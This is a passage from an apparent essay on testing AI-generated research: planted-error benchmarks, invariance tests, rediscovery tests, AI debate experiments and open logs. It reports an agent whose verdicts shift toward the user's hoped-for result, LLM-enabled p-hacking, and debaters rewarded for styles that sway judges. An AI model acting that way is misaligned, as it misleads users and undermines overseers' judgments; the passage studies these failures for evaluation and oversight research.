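A checker that finds nothing wrong with a paper may have missed errors. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the checker finds.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it, for example removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main outcome. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. From one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure, and none of the systems' reviews mentioned that the researchers might have left results out.

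GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in total, including those that identified the 71 errors it found. Nobody has checked whether the rest point to real faults in the original papers or are false alarms, so the share of all its comments that were right could be anywhere from about 14% to 100%.

A journal could use a checker's catch rate on planted errors to estimate how many errors remain in a new paper. If a checker that catches 71% of planted errors finds five that people confirm, the paper probably had about seven, so about two remain. This works only if real errors resemble planted ones, and Litvak says nobody knows whether they do. If the errors in published papers are mostly omissions, the checker will catch a smaller share of them than it did of the planted errors. *FLAWS* (2025) tries to make planted errors more realistic by having models write errors that undermine a paper's main claims, instead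 of picking from a fixed list.

The same method can test whether a model recognises a bad argument. The dataset built by Cooper and colleagues contains some closely matched critiques that could be used for this. Human raters scored the critique that misplaced the "ought" in the Aunt Dahlia argument near 0, and scored another that correctly places it in the second premise between 0.95 and 1. Both critiques are fluent, address the same argument and reject the same conclusion, so a grader that responds only to those features can't tell them apart.

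Researchers could make many more such pairs by damaging sound arguments. They might use "consent" in two senses, change "some citizens" to "all citizens", or delete a premise that the conclusion needs. The grader then has to pick the damaged version in each pair, and a grader that guesses would be right about half the time.

Planting errors can't cover every fault in political theory. The most serious fault in the paper Claude wrote for Mounk was that it omitted any explanation of how its concept differed from Harris's. Nobody can plant a false principle of justice, because people would first have to agree on which principles are false.

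### Changing what shouldn't matter

In an invariance test, a researcher gives an AI analyst the same data and question several times and changes only something irrelevant, such as the user's politics or the result the user hopes for. The test needs no ground truth, because if two versions get opposite verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

The test needs many runs because an agent's answers also vary by chance. If an agent finds support for a hypothesis in 10% of its runs, two runs of the same version will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Twenty runs per version are enough to reveal a jump like Claude Code's from 10% support to 90% under a confirmatory prompt. A researcher would need about 100 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 25% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

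A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. When Vivalt ran the same forecasts twice, GPT-6 Astra's answers moved by an average of only 0.011 standard deviations, but its average error was 0.098. An agent that answers "no effect" to everything would pass any invariance test, so researchers also need to make changes that should alter the verdict and check that it changes. For example, they might reverse the direction of the effect in the data or add a serious flaw to the research design.

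The equivalent test in political theory is to change who benefits from an argument. Suppose a model argues that a government which has just lost an election shouldn't appoint judges in its final month. If it reaches the opposite conclusion when only the parties are swapped, its argument didn't rest on a principle. If it reaches the same conclusion, it has applied a principle consistently, but the principle may still be a bad one.

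### Rediscovering later findings

Researchers could give a model trained only on text from before a certain date a problem first solved after that date, then compare its answer with the known solution. For example, they could test whether a model trained on text up to 1930 can derive Arrow's theorem of 1951.

Suitable models exist, but they are small. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several whose training text ends somewhere between 1875 and 1930. The largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters. It scored between 20% and 23% on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98%. The age of the text can't be the only reason for the gap, since Qwen2.5 7B, a small modern model, scored only 26%. If Talkie fails to find Arrow's theorem, that will therefore reveal little about what a frontier model could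 have done in its place. Zhang and Stadie similarly argue that, in backtests, a model old enough to be free of leakage is too outdated to stand in for a current one.

A success would also be hard to interpret. Asking whether any voting rule can meet Arrow's five conditions gives away much of the discovery, because choosing the conditions was a large part of his achievement. A modern editor's introduction to an old book could also end up in the training text and reveal later ideas. And if the model proposes a thousand ideas, one may match a later finding by luck, so researchers have to count the misses too.

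A more practical version tests a current model on findings from the months since its training ended. Vivalt's models predicted the results of experiments chosen for them. In a harder test, a model would propose its own hypotheses and be judged by which ones other researchers later confirm. That would identify sound, ordinary findings, but not an idea like Hirschman's exit and voice, whose value took years to become clear.

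### Letting models argue

In AI debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The judge may not have time to check every step of a long argument, but an opposing model can search for the weakest step and point to it, which leaves the judge much less to check. The method depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood.

Earlier evidence was encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The benefit was clearest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus.

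In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. About half the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
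|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

Only the gains for people and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. People who instead questioned a single AI advocate went from 51% to 49%. The debate group improved more, but it started ten points lower and finished only nine points higher, at 58%, which is not much better than guessing. With roughly a hundred people in each group, a nine-point difference at the end could easily be chance.

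Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Discussion between AI judges could even do harm when the judges are all copies of one model. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who had been given the correct belief abandoned it 17% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted the right answer only 9% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11% and 28%.

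Human judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people decide who was guilty in debates about detective stories. Adding jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing to one side's case moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, although the evidence in the story was the same. The study used only versions that had changed the mind of at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary change of style would probably matter less, but a debater trained to win would be rewarded for finding the styles that sway judges.

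All of these studies used questions with a right answer. A debate about whether the state may compel people to vote has no correct side, so the judge's verdict can't be checked, and a win may show only which case was more persuasive. The debate can still bring out objections that a reader would otherwise have missed. Researchers could measure that by planting a flaw in one side's argument and checking whether readers find it more often after a debate than after reading the argument alone.

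### Opening the record

Registered plans, public code and full logs let other people test a claim, though they aren't tests themselves. A registered plan limits how far researchers can adjust an analysis after seeing the results, and a full log shows which analyses they tried and dropped. AI agents can keep fuller logs than people because they can record every step automatically, while hardly any human researcher writes down every look at the data. If the log contains 53 estimates and the paper reports the most striking one, a reader knows to discount it.

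In practice, plans are often loose. Vivalt could match only 5,307 of the 14,103 questions drawn from registered plans to a result in the finished paper. Some of the rest may have been duplicates or appeared in a different form, but a plan this hard to match with its results doesn't constrain them much.

Public code helps only if somebody uses it. After Hall posted the code for Claude's extension of the mail-voting study, 70 people copied it. When he later had Claude search the copies for new ideas, virtually none contained any changes. He blames academic incentives, which reward original papers over work on other people's code. Agents may partly solve this, since they can rerun thousands of packages that no person would open.

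A log can mislead if the researcher ran the agent ten times and published only one run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) names a possible remedy in its title. If researchers fix their prompt and analysis now and commit to running them on a model that doesn't exist yet, they can't test several prompts on that model and pick the one that gives the answer they want. They would have to wait for the model's release, but that is rarely more than a few months away.

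Publishing a test's materials can also spoil the test. Litvak published the altered papers, the planted errors and every system's comments, so anyone can check whether the errors are real. Future models may train on that material, and Litvak accepts that publication makes this benchmark useless. Making a new one from ten other papers is fairly easy, but replacing a rediscovery test would be much harder because that requires training a whole model.

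### Which check fits which claim

| Claim | Checks that can test it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A coefficient: turnout rose by 2.1 points in these data | Public code and logs, with planted errors to measure how much the checker misses | Whether the data and variables mean what the paper says |
| A cause: the policy produced the rise | Registered plans, expert review, invariance tests, debate | What would have happened without the policy |
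| A forecast: the policy will raise turnout in Georgia | Prediction | Why it did or didn't |
| A general theory: democracies don't fight each other | Prediction over decades, debate; rediscovery tests the model rather than the theory | Which part is wrong when a prediction fails |
| A reading of a text: what Mill meant by liberty | Expert review, planted misquotations | Disputes between experts who know every passage |
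| The importance of a question | Expert review, weakly | Most of it, until other researchers have taken the question up |
| An inference: these premises support this conclusion | Planted flaws, debate, a proof checker if someone formalizes the argument | Whether the premises are true |
| A principle of justice | None | Whether the principle is right |

Some of these checks can find faults in the case for a principle of justice, such as an invalid step or a double standard, but none can establish that the principle is right. The principle makes no forecast that could fail, and experts may agree on it only because they share an upbringing. Someone who would deny the vote to everyone without property, regardless of party, passes an invariance test. A rediscovery test could check whether a model trained on text from before 1875 concludes that women should vote, but grading the answer would require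 assuming that we are right and most people who wrote that text were wrong. We have good reasons to think so, but they are moral arguments whose strength doesn't depend on the test.
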